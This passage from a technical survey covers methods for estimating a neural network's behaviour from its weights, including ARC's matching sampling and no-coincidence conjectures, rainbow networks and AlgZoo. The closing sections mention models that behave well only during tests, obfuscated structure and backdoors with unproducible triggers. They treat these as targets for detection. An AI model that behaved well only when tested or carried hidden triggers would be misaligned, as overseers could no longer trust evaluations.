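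Grünwald and Vitányi also give an example that suggests how to test such a distribution. Someone sending a picture of rain over a slow connection could just say that it shows rain, and the receiver could draw the drops at random. The drops would be in different places, but the new picture would serve as well as the original if their exact positions didn't matter. Similarly, we can sample new weights from a proposed distribution and check whether the resulting network still performs its task.

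Sophistication is not a practical measure. Like Kolmogorov complexity, it cannot be computed in general, and Finzi and colleagues point out that no proof can show that a particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain constant, often no more than a few thousand bits. Sophistication also puts no limit on how long a program can run. AlphaZero learned board games from their rules alone, so a short training program and a random seed are enough to reproduce its weights. By this measure, those weights contain almost no structure, despite the network's abilities.

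Finzi and colleagues therefore limit the running time. For random data X and a time limit T, they look for the program P that runs within the limit and minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the program's length, which they call epiplexity, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's probabilities. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity when T is polynomial. Weights generated from a short seed therefore count as random, which is how they look to any analyst without the seed. But an encrypted message also counts as random, because the measure captures only the structure that an observer can find in the available time.

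### ARC's compression proposal and its counterexample

The Alignment Research Center hopes to use these ideas to turn worst-case instances into average-case ones. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the reasoning is that a very unusual set of weights can be a typical set drawn from some other distribution. ARC's *Competing with sampling* makes this more precise for computer programs. It defines a program as efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program can rebuild it, in time proportional to its length, and then run it. The proposal has two steps:

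1. Find a mechanistic estimator that works on every program that is not efficiently compressible.
2. For any other program, supply a compressed version, check that it is valid, and run the estimator on that instead.

The compressed version computes the same function, so it has the same average output. If nobody can efficiently compress it further, the first step applies to it.

A counting argument supports a weaker version of the claim that an estimator that works on random programs also works on every incompressible one. Suppose the estimator fails on a fraction 2^(−100) of all million-bit programs. We could list the failures in order and identify each by its position, which takes 999,900 bits. Every failure therefore has a description almost 100 bits shorter than the program itself.

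But to recover the program from its position, we would have to test the estimator on up to 2^1,000,000 candidates. So the argument shows that failures have low Kolmogorov complexity, but not that they are efficiently compressible. ARC's proposal also assumes that whatever misleads the estimator is a structure from which we can rebuild the program quickly. ARC offers this assumption as an intuition, not a theorem.

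The Alignment Research Center has since described a case in which the approach fails as stated. Suppose a model first applies a one-way function g to its weights θ and then uses the result, z = g(θ), in place of the weights. Let θ and z each have 1,000 bits, and suppose the last 500 bits of z are zero. If g behaves like a random function, about 2^500 settings of θ produce such a z. The set of these settings has a short description, and θ can be a typical member of it, so θ has low sophistication.

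However, that description doesn't help anyone rebuild θ. They would have to find an input for which g's output ends in 500 zeros, and a one-way function is designed to make such a search infeasible. So θ is not efficiently compressible in general, and the estimator from the first step has to handle it uncompressed, even though half of z is zeros. ARC suggests compressing z instead of θ. This works for the example, but an analyst would need to know which intermediate result to compress.

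The counterexample rules out the general claim but is little evidence about ordinary training. A standard layer multiplies its inputs directly by its weights. A large network could compute a one-way function of some of its weights in its early layers, but there is no obvious reason for gradient descent to produce this computation. The more practical difficulty is finding any compressed description of a real network. For a case like AlphaZero, ARC suggests a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last, but acknowledges that it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example.

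### Rainbow networks

Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, carried out the redrawing test on image classifiers. In the version they tested, each layer's weights come from a Gaussian distribution that matches the trained layer in only one respect, the covariance of its weights. If W is the weight matrix of a layer with d neurons, one per row, they estimate the covariance as

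C = WᵀW/d.

The matrix C measures how strongly the neurons as a group respond to each direction in their input. For independent weights with variance 1, C is close to the identity matrix when the layer has many more neurons than inputs. Redrawing the layer means replacing each neuron's weights with a random draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance C.

This is simple for a single layer, but the second layer's weights refer to the first layer's neurons by position. If the first layer is new, its seventh neuron has nothing to do with the old seventh neuron. The solution uses the fact that, in a wide layer, the dot product between the outputs for two images is a sum over many neurons and hardly depends on which ones were drawn. The old and new layers therefore give nearly the same dot products for every pair of images. Two sets of points with the same dot products differ only by a rotation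 (possibly with a reflection), so a rotation can translate between the layers. The procedure is:

1. Estimate C for every layer of the trained network.
2. Draw new weights for the first layer.
3. Run the training images through both networks and find the rotation that best maps the new layer's outputs onto the old ones.
4. Rotate the next layer's covariance to match, draw that layer's weights, and continue in the same way.
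5. Rotate the weights of the final classifier to match the last redrawn layer.

The main test used a scattering network with seven hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10. A scattering network is a convolutional network in which each layer slides small, fixed filters across the image and learns only how to mix the resulting maps, called channels. At the largest width tested, the trained network classified 92 per cent of new images correctly and the redrawn one 85 per cent. Retraining only the redrawn network's final classifier raised its accuracy to 89 per cent.

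Most of the accuracy remained, although the error rate rose from 8 to 15 per cent, or to 11 per cent with the retrained classifier. Most comparable methods that don't learn their features stay below 83 per cent accuracy, which suggests that the covariances contain useful learned information. But Guth and colleagues also cite a method with an untrained kernel that reached 90 per cent, so accuracy alone doesn't prove this.

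The weights provide further evidence. If the Gaussian model is right, multiplying a trained matrix by C^(−1/2) should leave a matrix of independent noise. Guth and colleagues estimated the covariance C by averaging the aligned covariances of 50 trained networks, because using a matrix's own covariance would force its nonzero singular values to be equal whether or not the model is right. In the sixth layer, this correction reduced the share of squared singular values outside the Marchenko-Pastur range from more than 25 per cent to 8 per cent. The researchers note that a statistical test could still distinguish trained weights from Gaussian draws.

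Training also left the starting noise surprisingly intact. The weights W at any point in training were approximately

W ≈ W₀C^(1/2),

where W₀ is the initialisation and only C changes. Training stretched the whole group of neurons along certain directions, with little movement of neurons relative to each other. The learned change is then about W₀(C^(1/2) − I), where I is the identity matrix. It depends on the noise, contrary to the assumption of the standard planted model. In these networks, the structured distribution is a better description of training than a spike added independently of the noise.

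### What the covariance misses

The Gaussian approximation got worse as the networks got narrower, and it was inadequate for scattering networks trained on ImageNet at the widths people use in practice. It also can't describe networks that learn their own spatial filters, because individual filters specialise in particular orientations and frequencies, which a single Gaussian distribution can't reproduce.

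A small example shows why specialisation matters. Suppose a layer has two inputs, and its neurons have weights (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in equal numbers, so each neuron responds to only one input. The average ReLU output across neurons is (|x₁| + |x₂|)/4. For inputs of length 1, this is 0.25 along either axis and about 0.35 along a diagonal.

Gaussian weights with the same covariance have variance ½ on each input. Neurons with these weights have an average output of about 0.28 in every direction, because the distribution is rotationally symmetric. The redrawn layer has therefore lost the difference between the axes and the diagonals, and no rotation can restore it. The covariance records which directions matter to the layer as a whole, but not how the layer divides them among its neurons. Guth and colleagues suggest that a mixture of several Gaussians might do better.

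A full covariance is also not very compact. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 neurons has 262,144 weights, and its covariance contains 131,328 separate numbers. The description is compact only if few directions matter. In a smaller scattering network with layers 128 wide, about 30 directions per layer were enough for nearly all the accuracy. If 30 directions were also enough at width 512, about 15,000 numbers would describe them.

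Different networks may also share part of the description. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, compared networks trained on different natural image datasets. After alignment, the leading directions of their weight covariances were similar over a range of layers. The patterns in their spatial filters were nearly the same across datasets, and one network learned almost the same patterns from ImageNet images with random labels. Some of the structure that the distribution must include therefore seems to come from natural images in general, not from a particular task.

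A distribution can match many statistics of the weights without capturing what a network has learned. *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks* (Hirst and Ramgoolam, 2025) fits a Gaussian model with 13 parameters to each layer's weights across many small networks trained on handwritten digits. The model allows weights to be correlated but treats all positions in a layer alike. It fits well after training, when independent Gaussians no longer do. But 13 numbers per layer can't specify how to recognise digits, so we shouldn't expect weights drawn from this model to classify them.

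Their fit got worse in some respects as the layers got wider, whereas the rainbow approximation improved. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the rainbow model gives each layer a separate variance for every direction and aligns the layer with the one before it.

### Calculating with a structured distribution

Rainbow networks are attractive to analyze partly because many formulas for independent weights have direct counterparts. For example, if the previous layer's outputs are h, a neuron's pre-activation has variance hᵀCh, where C is the covariance of the neuron's weights, instead of a constant times the squared length of h. *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features* (Schröder et al., 2024) derives closed formulas for the covariance of the features that Gaussian rainbow networks compute, and uses them to predict the error of a final layer trained on those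 features.

Other questions are harder even if the distribution is known exactly. One of ARC's test problems is to estimate the probability that a random input has a non-negative dot product with every vector in a list. ARC reports a mechanistic method that is competitive with sampling when the vectors are independent draws with no preferred direction. ARC believes it can also handle a covariance with one special direction if the vectors' mean lies along that direction, but it had no solution for general covariances. A correct rainbow description of a trained network would therefore not immediately give an estimator for that network.

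### Random networks that fit the data

Another candidate distribution can be defined without measuring the trained weights, by drawing weights at random, as at initialisation, and keeping only the networks that classify every training example correctly. The volume hypothesis is that most of these networks generalise well, so gradient descent would succeed just by finding a typical one.

This can be true only if random weights produce some functions more often than others. If a random network were equally likely to produce any labelling of the images, a typical network that fit the training images would do no better than guessing on new ones. Teney and colleagues showed in 2024 that untrained networks are strongly biased towards some functions. Networks with ReLUs tend to compute simple functions, ones that vary slowly with the input, whatever the size of their weights. With some other activation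 functions, larger weights give more complicated functions. The bias towards simplicity comes from particular design choices and isn't a property of neural networks in general.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard and colleagues compared networks trained by gradient descent with random networks that fit the same training data. They trained networks many times and counted how often they got each function, meaning a particular list of labels for a fixed set of test images. They then estimated how often a random network that fits the training data would compute the same function, using Gaussian process approximations where they could not sample directly. The two probabilities were strongly correlated, and the same small group of functions accounted for most of the probability in both cases. They concluded that gradient descent is not the main source of the networks' preference for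 simple functions, though it does cause smaller differences.

Chiang and colleagues tested the idea more directly in 2023 with an algorithm called guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a network fits all the training data. Its accuracy was comparable to that of gradient descent, but only with very small training sets. If every labelling were equally likely, fitting 32 examples with two possible labels would take about four billion draws, and each further example would double that number.

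### A proof that typical fitting networks can generalise

Buzaglo and colleagues proved a version of the volume hypothesis in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024). They assume that a narrow teacher network produced the labels. Let p be the probability that a random student network computes exactly the same function as the teacher. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows:

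- A network that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn).
- Networks that match the teacher always fit, so at least a fraction p of all random networks fit the data.
- On average over datasets, bad networks therefore make up at most a fraction e^(−εn)/p of those that fit.

The number of examples needed is thus roughly ln(1/p)/ε, and p can be much larger than one would expect from the student's size. Suppose each weight takes one of 256 values, including zero, with equal probability. The teacher has 100 inputs and 10 hidden neurons, and the student has 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons. The student matches the teacher if ten of its hidden neurons copy the teacher's and the other 90 have output weights of zero, in which case the 9,000 input weights of those 90 neurons can take any values.

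This fixes only 1,100 of the student's 10,100 weights, so p is at least 256^(−1100). About 61,000 examples are enough to ensure that, on average, 99 per cent of the networks that fit them are at least 90 per cent accurate. If every weight had to be right, the same calculation would give 560,000 examples. Each extra hidden neuron in the student adds only about 55 examples to the requirement.

### How gradient descent differs from a random draw

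Gradient descent does not always behave like a random draw, however. Peleg and Hein compared it with guess-and-check in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), again with few training examples. Wider networks generalised better when trained by gradient descent, but randomly drawn networks that fit the training data did not benefit from width in the same way. In these experiments, the benefit of width therefore came from gradient descent. Greater depth made both kinds of network generalise worse, so that harm came from the architecture.

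In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander and colleagues proved a similar result about width for matrix factorisation, where the task is to recover a simple matrix from a limited number of measurements, using a product of weight matrices as the model. Guess-and-check generalises worse as the weight matrices get wider, in a setting where gradient descent still generalises. A rough explanation is that each entry of a product of wide random matrices is a sum of many terms, so the entries become nearly independent. Choosing a product that matches some of the target's entries then does little to make the others match.

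In the same model, greater depth improves guess-and-check, whereas Peleg and Hein found the opposite in their classifiers. A product of many random matrices stretches a few directions far more than the rest, which suits a target with only a few important directions. The effect of depth therefore seems to depend on how well the architecture's inductive bias matches the task.

Training set size may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, observed that experiments for and against the hypothesis had used training sets of very different sizes. They studied sizes in between, using a method from physics to estimate how many settings of a binary network reach each combination of training and test accuracy. The advantage of gradient descent over randomly chosen networks that fit the training data generally shrank as the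 training set grew.

The bound e^(−εn)/p is consistent with this. Under the bound, when there are few examples, most of the networks that fit them could be bad, so how the algorithm chooses among them matters. With enough examples, almost all fitting networks are good, and gradient descent has less room to improve on a random choice.

Even where the volume hypothesis holds, it has limited use for analysing weights. The experiments compare the functions that networks compute or their accuracy on new data, and very different weights can compute the same function. Requiring a network to fit the data also makes its weights depend on one another across layers, so cumulant propagation no longer applies. A rainbow distribution describes fewer networks, but an analyst can draw from it one layer at a time, without searching for weights that fit the data.

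## Estimating behaviour when an explanation of the structure is supplied

A structured distribution over weights is one way to give an estimation algorithm information about what is unusual about a network. Advice is more general, since it can be any extra information about the network's structure. In ARC's plans, advice may be as long as the network itself and just as hard for a person to read, because only an algorithm has to use it. This raises the questions of whether good enough advice always exists and whether anyone could find it.

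### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic estimator with suitable advice can be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. To state it, let the network f have weights θ and take two inputs, a context c and a random input x. The estimator G receives θ, the advice, a context c and a tolerance ε, and has to estimate the average of f(c, x) over x. For every ε it must meet three conditions:

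1. Its running time is at most a constant multiple of the time that 1/ε² runs of the network take.
2. Its error satisfies E_c[(G − E_x[f(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x f(c, x)].
3. It is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the error condition is the mean squared error of averaging the outputs of 1/ε² random runs. If the output has variance 1 and ε is 0.01, the estimator can use about as much computation as 10,000 runs, and its mean squared error must be at most 1/10,000.

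The contexts prevent a trivial solution. Without them, there would be only one average to estimate, and the advice could contain it. With 100-bit contexts there are 2^100 averages, far too many to list in advice that is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, so the advice has to contain information about the network that helps estimate most of them. The condition covers random contexts rather than every context because a context could contain a complicated program for the network to run, which advice written beforehand could not explain.

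ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is only partly precise. ARC illustrates it with an example about prime factors. Each whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and we want the average score of the numbers up to 2^30. Suppose we check 1,000 of them and their scores add up to 40. Sampling would give an estimate of 0.04. A mechanistic estimator with no reason to expect a bias would assume that the unchecked numbers average zero and return 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. If there were a bias, the reason for it would have to come from the advice. The estimator may choose at random which numbers to check, as long as it doesn't generalise from them.

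The principle has three versions:

| Version | Weights | Advice | Error averaged over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random draws | None | The weights |
| Best advice | Any, even the worst possible | The best possible within the length limit | Contexts |
| Train and explain | The result of a training algorithm | Built during training, at comparable cost | Contexts and training runs |

In the random version, the weights themselves serve as the context. Only this version has substantial results so far, including cumulant propagation for wide random networks. ARC also reports methods for random logical formulas and for permanents (a relative of the determinant) of random matrices.

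Unlike the best-advice version, the train-and-explain version covers how to find the advice. A training algorithm turns a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, into trained weights. For every such algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that turns the same seed into advice and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If it took exactly as long as training, developers would need twice the computing time to produce a network they could analyse.

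The estimator doesn't have to check that its advice is true. Suppose a network's outputs on a million inputs look like coin flips between +1 and −1, and θ has 1,000 bits. For a typical θ the average output is around 0.001 in size, but for the most extreme of the 2^1000 settings it is about 0.037. If someone tried every setting and picked that one, no structure would explain its average. Someone who watched the search could say that the setting was extreme, but couldn't give a short proof of it. ARC therefore accepts unproven advice, and estimates that a version with checkable advice would have to allow more computation by a factor equal to the length of θ.

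### Why advice might be enough

Suppose a logic circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, but a rough calculation suggests 50 per cent. Sampling would begin to detect the difference after about 10,000 runs. ARC describes two ways a mechanistic estimator could detect it.

The circuit may use the same input in several places. For example, if we treat the two halves of "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)" as independent, we get a probability of 1/16, but the correct probability is 1/8 because both halves contain x₂. Advice can point out the shared input.

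Alternatively, the output may depend on only the first 10 bits, and 49 per cent of the 1,024 possible cases may happen to give a 1. Nothing explains that percentage, but the advice can include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. The estimator can then check all 1,024 cases and get the exact answer with about a tenth of the runs. If it could check only 512 cases, it would count half of the rest as giving a 1, and its squared error would be about a quarter of that from 512 random runs. The gain is small because most of the work is checking cases that have no pattern, which is why the principle is limited to matching sampling. ARC expects a much larger advantage when a network has a lot of structure.

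The argument assumes that any large discrepancy comes either from structure that short advice can describe or from chance that the estimator can check directly.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are logic circuits that never give the same output for two different inputs. Each circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits, and it has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

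There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If C scrambled its inputs at random, each of their outputs would end in n zeros with probability 2^(−n), so the probability of P would be about

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, we would expect about 1,000 of the million relevant inputs to violate P, and the chance that none does is about 10^(−445). Some circuits do satisfy P, but for a clear reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

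The conjecture, which has the same form as the version for random networks, is that some polynomial-time checker V accepts short advice for every circuit with property P but accepts no advice for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits.

ARC first tried a simpler property than P, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. A checker could verify that without advice by testing a few random inputs. Testing doesn't work for P, because even an ordinary random circuit violates it on only about one in 2^n of the inputs tested.

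### Why 99 per cent is different from 100 per cent

If V had to reject every circuit that lacks P, whatever the advice, acceptance would prove that the circuit has P, and such proofs would settle a much larger class of problems. For any logical formula D(x) with n variables, we can build a circuit on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, that leaves everything unchanged if D(x) is true and flips every bit of z if D(x) is false. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when x is a solution of D. The circuit therefore has P exactly when D has no solution.

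A perfect checker would therefore give every unsolvable formula a short proof that it is unsolvable. That would mean NP = coNP, where NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers do. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, and ARC's researchers agree in the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

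The same argument fails with 99 per cent. The circuits built from formulas have an easily recognised layout and are a tiny share of all circuits, so V can accept every one of them without determining whether the formula has a solution. In general, V only has to detect that a circuit is unusual in a way that could produce P. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n has about a 37 per cent chance of having P, so V can reasonably accept all such circuits, including those without P.

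ARC's researchers believe the conjecture but report that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* also leans towards the view that it is false. It shows that, under an extra assumption, if a checker works for 99 per cent of the circuits without P, then there are checkers that work for any share below 100 per cent, though their running time may grow very quickly. It also points out that disproving the conjecture would prove NP ≠ coNP, and therefore P ≠ NP, so a disproof is likely to be very hard to find.

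There is little direct evidence. Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, reports that in experiments, small circuits with the property had very obvious structure, but small circuits are the easiest case. A simpler version, about random graphs with far more triangles than expected, has been proved, but ARC concluded that triangle counting was too simple a setting for learning much about circuits.

### What the conjecture would mean for trained networks

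A trained network's low error would be an outrageous coincidence if its weights were random. If the conjecture is true and also holds for networks, whatever makes a trained network work should leave evidence that a checker can confirm. Dunbar and Aaronson state a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks but take no position on whether it is true. They argue that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits can be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

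Both inferences are loose. If the conjecture is true, short advice exists, but finding it could still be infeasible, just as a planted clique can be hard to find even when it is easy to check. The checker also outputs only yes or no, whereas a network's average output is a number. If the conjecture is false, the counterexamples might be circuits that gradient descent never produces. ARC still treats the conjecture as important to its plans and has said that a disproof might lead it to change direction.

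### A network with a trained second layer

ARC's first serious attempt at trained weights uses a network with one very wide hidden layer. The hidden weights are random and fixed, and gradient descent trains only the output weights v. The network applies a second activation function to the weighted sum of its hidden neurons, so the exact formula for one hidden layer no longer gives the average output. The estimator has to match sampling for every v, on average over the random hidden weights and with Gaussian inputs.

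Cumulant propagation can fail here because some choices of v make high-order dependences between neurons add up instead of cancelling. ARC therefore approximates the weighted sum by a polynomial in the inputs. The coefficients of its degree-d terms form an array with one entry for every list of d inputs. An infinite series in these arrays gives the cumulants of the weighted sum, and the estimator can use these cumulants to calculate the average output.

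The advice supplies the arrays. With 100 inputs, the arrays up to degree three have about a million entries, so they fit within the length limit if v also has a million entries, one for each hidden neuron. ARC believes that an algorithm could also learn the arrays while gradient descent trains v, as the train-and-explain version requires.

Adding up the series is the unsolved part. If the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input, there is enough time to do it by brute force. For layers that are merely large, ARC reported only partial progress in 2025. Even a full solution would not cover deeper networks, hidden layers of ordinary width or networks in which training changes both layers. In 2026 ARC wrote that it did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem with structured weights, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

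### AlgZoo: trained networks small enough to examine by hand

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, each of which performs a simple algorithmic task. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second largest. Such a network keeps a list of hidden values h and updates it for each number x by the rule

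h_new = ReLU(Ah + bx).

After the last number, the network multiplies h by a third matrix to get a score for each position, and its answer is the position with the highest score.

For lists of two numbers, ARC found a perfect network by hand. It has two hidden values, which start at zero and change as follows:

h₁ → ReLU(−h₁ + h₂ + x) and h₂ → ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − x).

The scores are h₁ − h₂ for the first position and h₂ − h₁ for the second. If the numbers are 3 and 1, the hidden values become (3, 0) and then (0, 2). The scores are −2 and 2, so the network correctly picks the second position.

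The trained network of this kind has 10 weights and is wrong on about one in 13,000 random lists. Its two inputs define a plane, which the ReLUs divide into wedges. Within each wedge, the difference between the two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive a₀ and a₁. The answer should change on the line x₀ = x₁. In the two wedges where the network's answer changes, a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2^11, so its line is very slightly tilted. The network is wrong only between this line and the correct one, a region that covers about 1/(2π × 2^11) of all directions, or one in 13,000. These few calculations give an estimate that sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to match.

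ARC also measures understanding by surprise accounting, which counts in bits how surprising the network's accuracy is once we have the explanation. A check that a random network would pass half the time adds one bit. In the 10-weight network, the signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, four comparisons of a₀ and a₁ for 4, and the two near-equalities for 22. The estimate is almost exact, so no further surprise remains and the total is 40 bits. ARC calls a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, but nobody has measured how many bits training used.

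The next network ARC studied closely takes three numbers as input, has 32 weights and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Even for a network this small, checking every case separately would take too many bits, so the researchers used approximate symmetries between cases to shorten the work. They roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and think they understand the network more or less fully.

The researchers' explanations become incomplete at a network with 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. The number of linear pieces grows exponentially with the length of the list, so nobody can check them all. The researchers worked out roughly what 5 of the network's 16 hidden neurons compute. For example, one computes the largest earlier number, and another computes the largest number excluding one particular position. A handmade network with 22 neurons uses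 ten maxima of this second kind and reaches 99 per cent accuracy. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have denser connections, and nobody has matched them to the handmade design.

Nobody has turned this partial understanding into an estimate of the network's accuracy that competes with sampling, and ARC would consider doing so a major breakthrough. Sampling needs only 10,000 random lists to measure the accuracy with a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. This is discouraging because the network is millions of times smaller than a large language model. But the analysis was mostly manual, and ARC's aim is an algorithm that does this work itself. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests testing such an algorithm by adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies of the network.

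### Why the finished weights may not be enough

If obfuscation is possible, an adversary can use it to hide a network's structure from any efficient method that has only the finished weights. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record each structure as it appears in the weights.

Wu and colleagues reach a similar view from their work on random networks. They suggest treating trained weights as a structured part, which training has selected for low error, plus a random part. They expect that separating the two will require the training record.

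The obfuscation argument is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces obfuscated networks. For ordinary networks, the training record may be useful for estimating behaviour but not necessary.

Watching training also has practical limits. Developers often start from an existing model and train it further. If nobody recorded how the original model acquired its structure, the explaining algorithm would have to begin with that model's finished weights. An outsider who receives a model might not be able to trust the record that comes with it. Even with a complete and accurate record, no known algorithm can recognise arbitrary structure as it forms.

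### Objections to the search for explanations

David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center, has examined several obstacles to its programme, including facts that a network has picked up from its data. For example, a language model that reads "Barack" predicts "Obama", but nothing in the weights explains why these words go together. The advice has to assume some facts of this kind. But if it could also assume that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, the estimate would miss a model that behaves well only during tests, so someone has to decide which facts need an explanation.

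Under ARC's 2026 approach, an analyst may learn about the data by sampling but must analyse the network mechanistically. ARC reasons that training has optimised the weights to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, while nothing has optimised the facts of nature in this way.

Suppose, for example, that the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and we want the average of x². We can estimate the mean from T samples and use it to calculate the average of x². If the true mean is 1, the squared error is about 4/T, compared with 6/T for averaging x² over the samples.

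This answer works well for chess or arithmetic, where the rules fully define the data and everything should be explainable. Wu and colleagues conjecture that one could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play each other. The answer is less convincing when the inputs come from people or AI systems that may be trying to mislead the model. ARC acknowledges that it has spent very little time on real data.

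Another objection is that the search for explanations could waste effort. A model may know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity explains both. A search for the best explanation of these facts could derive Newton's laws, which the model never learned, and run out of time before reaching anything relevant to safety. The current form of the principle partly avoids this, because the advice only has to describe structure that the network has, and the estimator checks unexplained details directly, as with the 1,024 cases above. But the advice must then cover everything the network has learned, which is more ambitious than explaining one chosen behaviour.

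A deeper objection is that explanations would have to combine logical proof with statistical reasoning, and no general theory does this. For example, a network could search for counterexamples to a mathematical claim and output 1 only if it finds one. If the claim is true, the average output is 0, and the explanation is whatever makes the claim true. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any given system of axioms leaves some true claims without a proof. Statistical shortcuts don't avoid the problem, because they rely on assumptions, such as that two parts of the network behave independently, which are themselves mathematical claims that may be false.

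The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replies that advice can be weaker than a proof. It even expects that its no-coincidence conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. This reply answers the objection in principle, but there is still no general theory. Methods for particular kinds of network look much more achievable than a universal estimator.

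### Rare harmful outputs

The main practical aim of this research is to find harmful behaviour that is too rare to show up in tests. Matching the accuracy of sampling is not enough for this. If an output occurs with probability 10^(−12) and the estimator can use as much computation as a million runs, the error condition allows a typical error of 10^(−9), a thousand times the true probability, so an estimator that always returned zero would pass. ARC is counting on estimators that match sampling on every network to do far better on networks with a lot of structure.

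ARC gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^(−18). Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs, whereas seeing one catastrophe would take about 10^18. But if a hidden mechanism makes the three conditions occur together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

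For random networks, cumulant methods already estimate some probabilities that sampling would miss. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, also reports that methods using a network's internals beat naive sampling. Wu and colleagues hope that developers could eventually train a model to reduce the estimated probability of a dangerous event. Ordinary training may never encounter the event and so cannot correct it, but an accurate estimate would give gradient descent a quantity to reduce.

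No amount of sampling will find some triggers. As with the signature backdoor, a model could respond to an input nobody can produce, such as the prime factors of a number nobody knows how to factor. Developers would have to find such behaviour by analysing the model itself.
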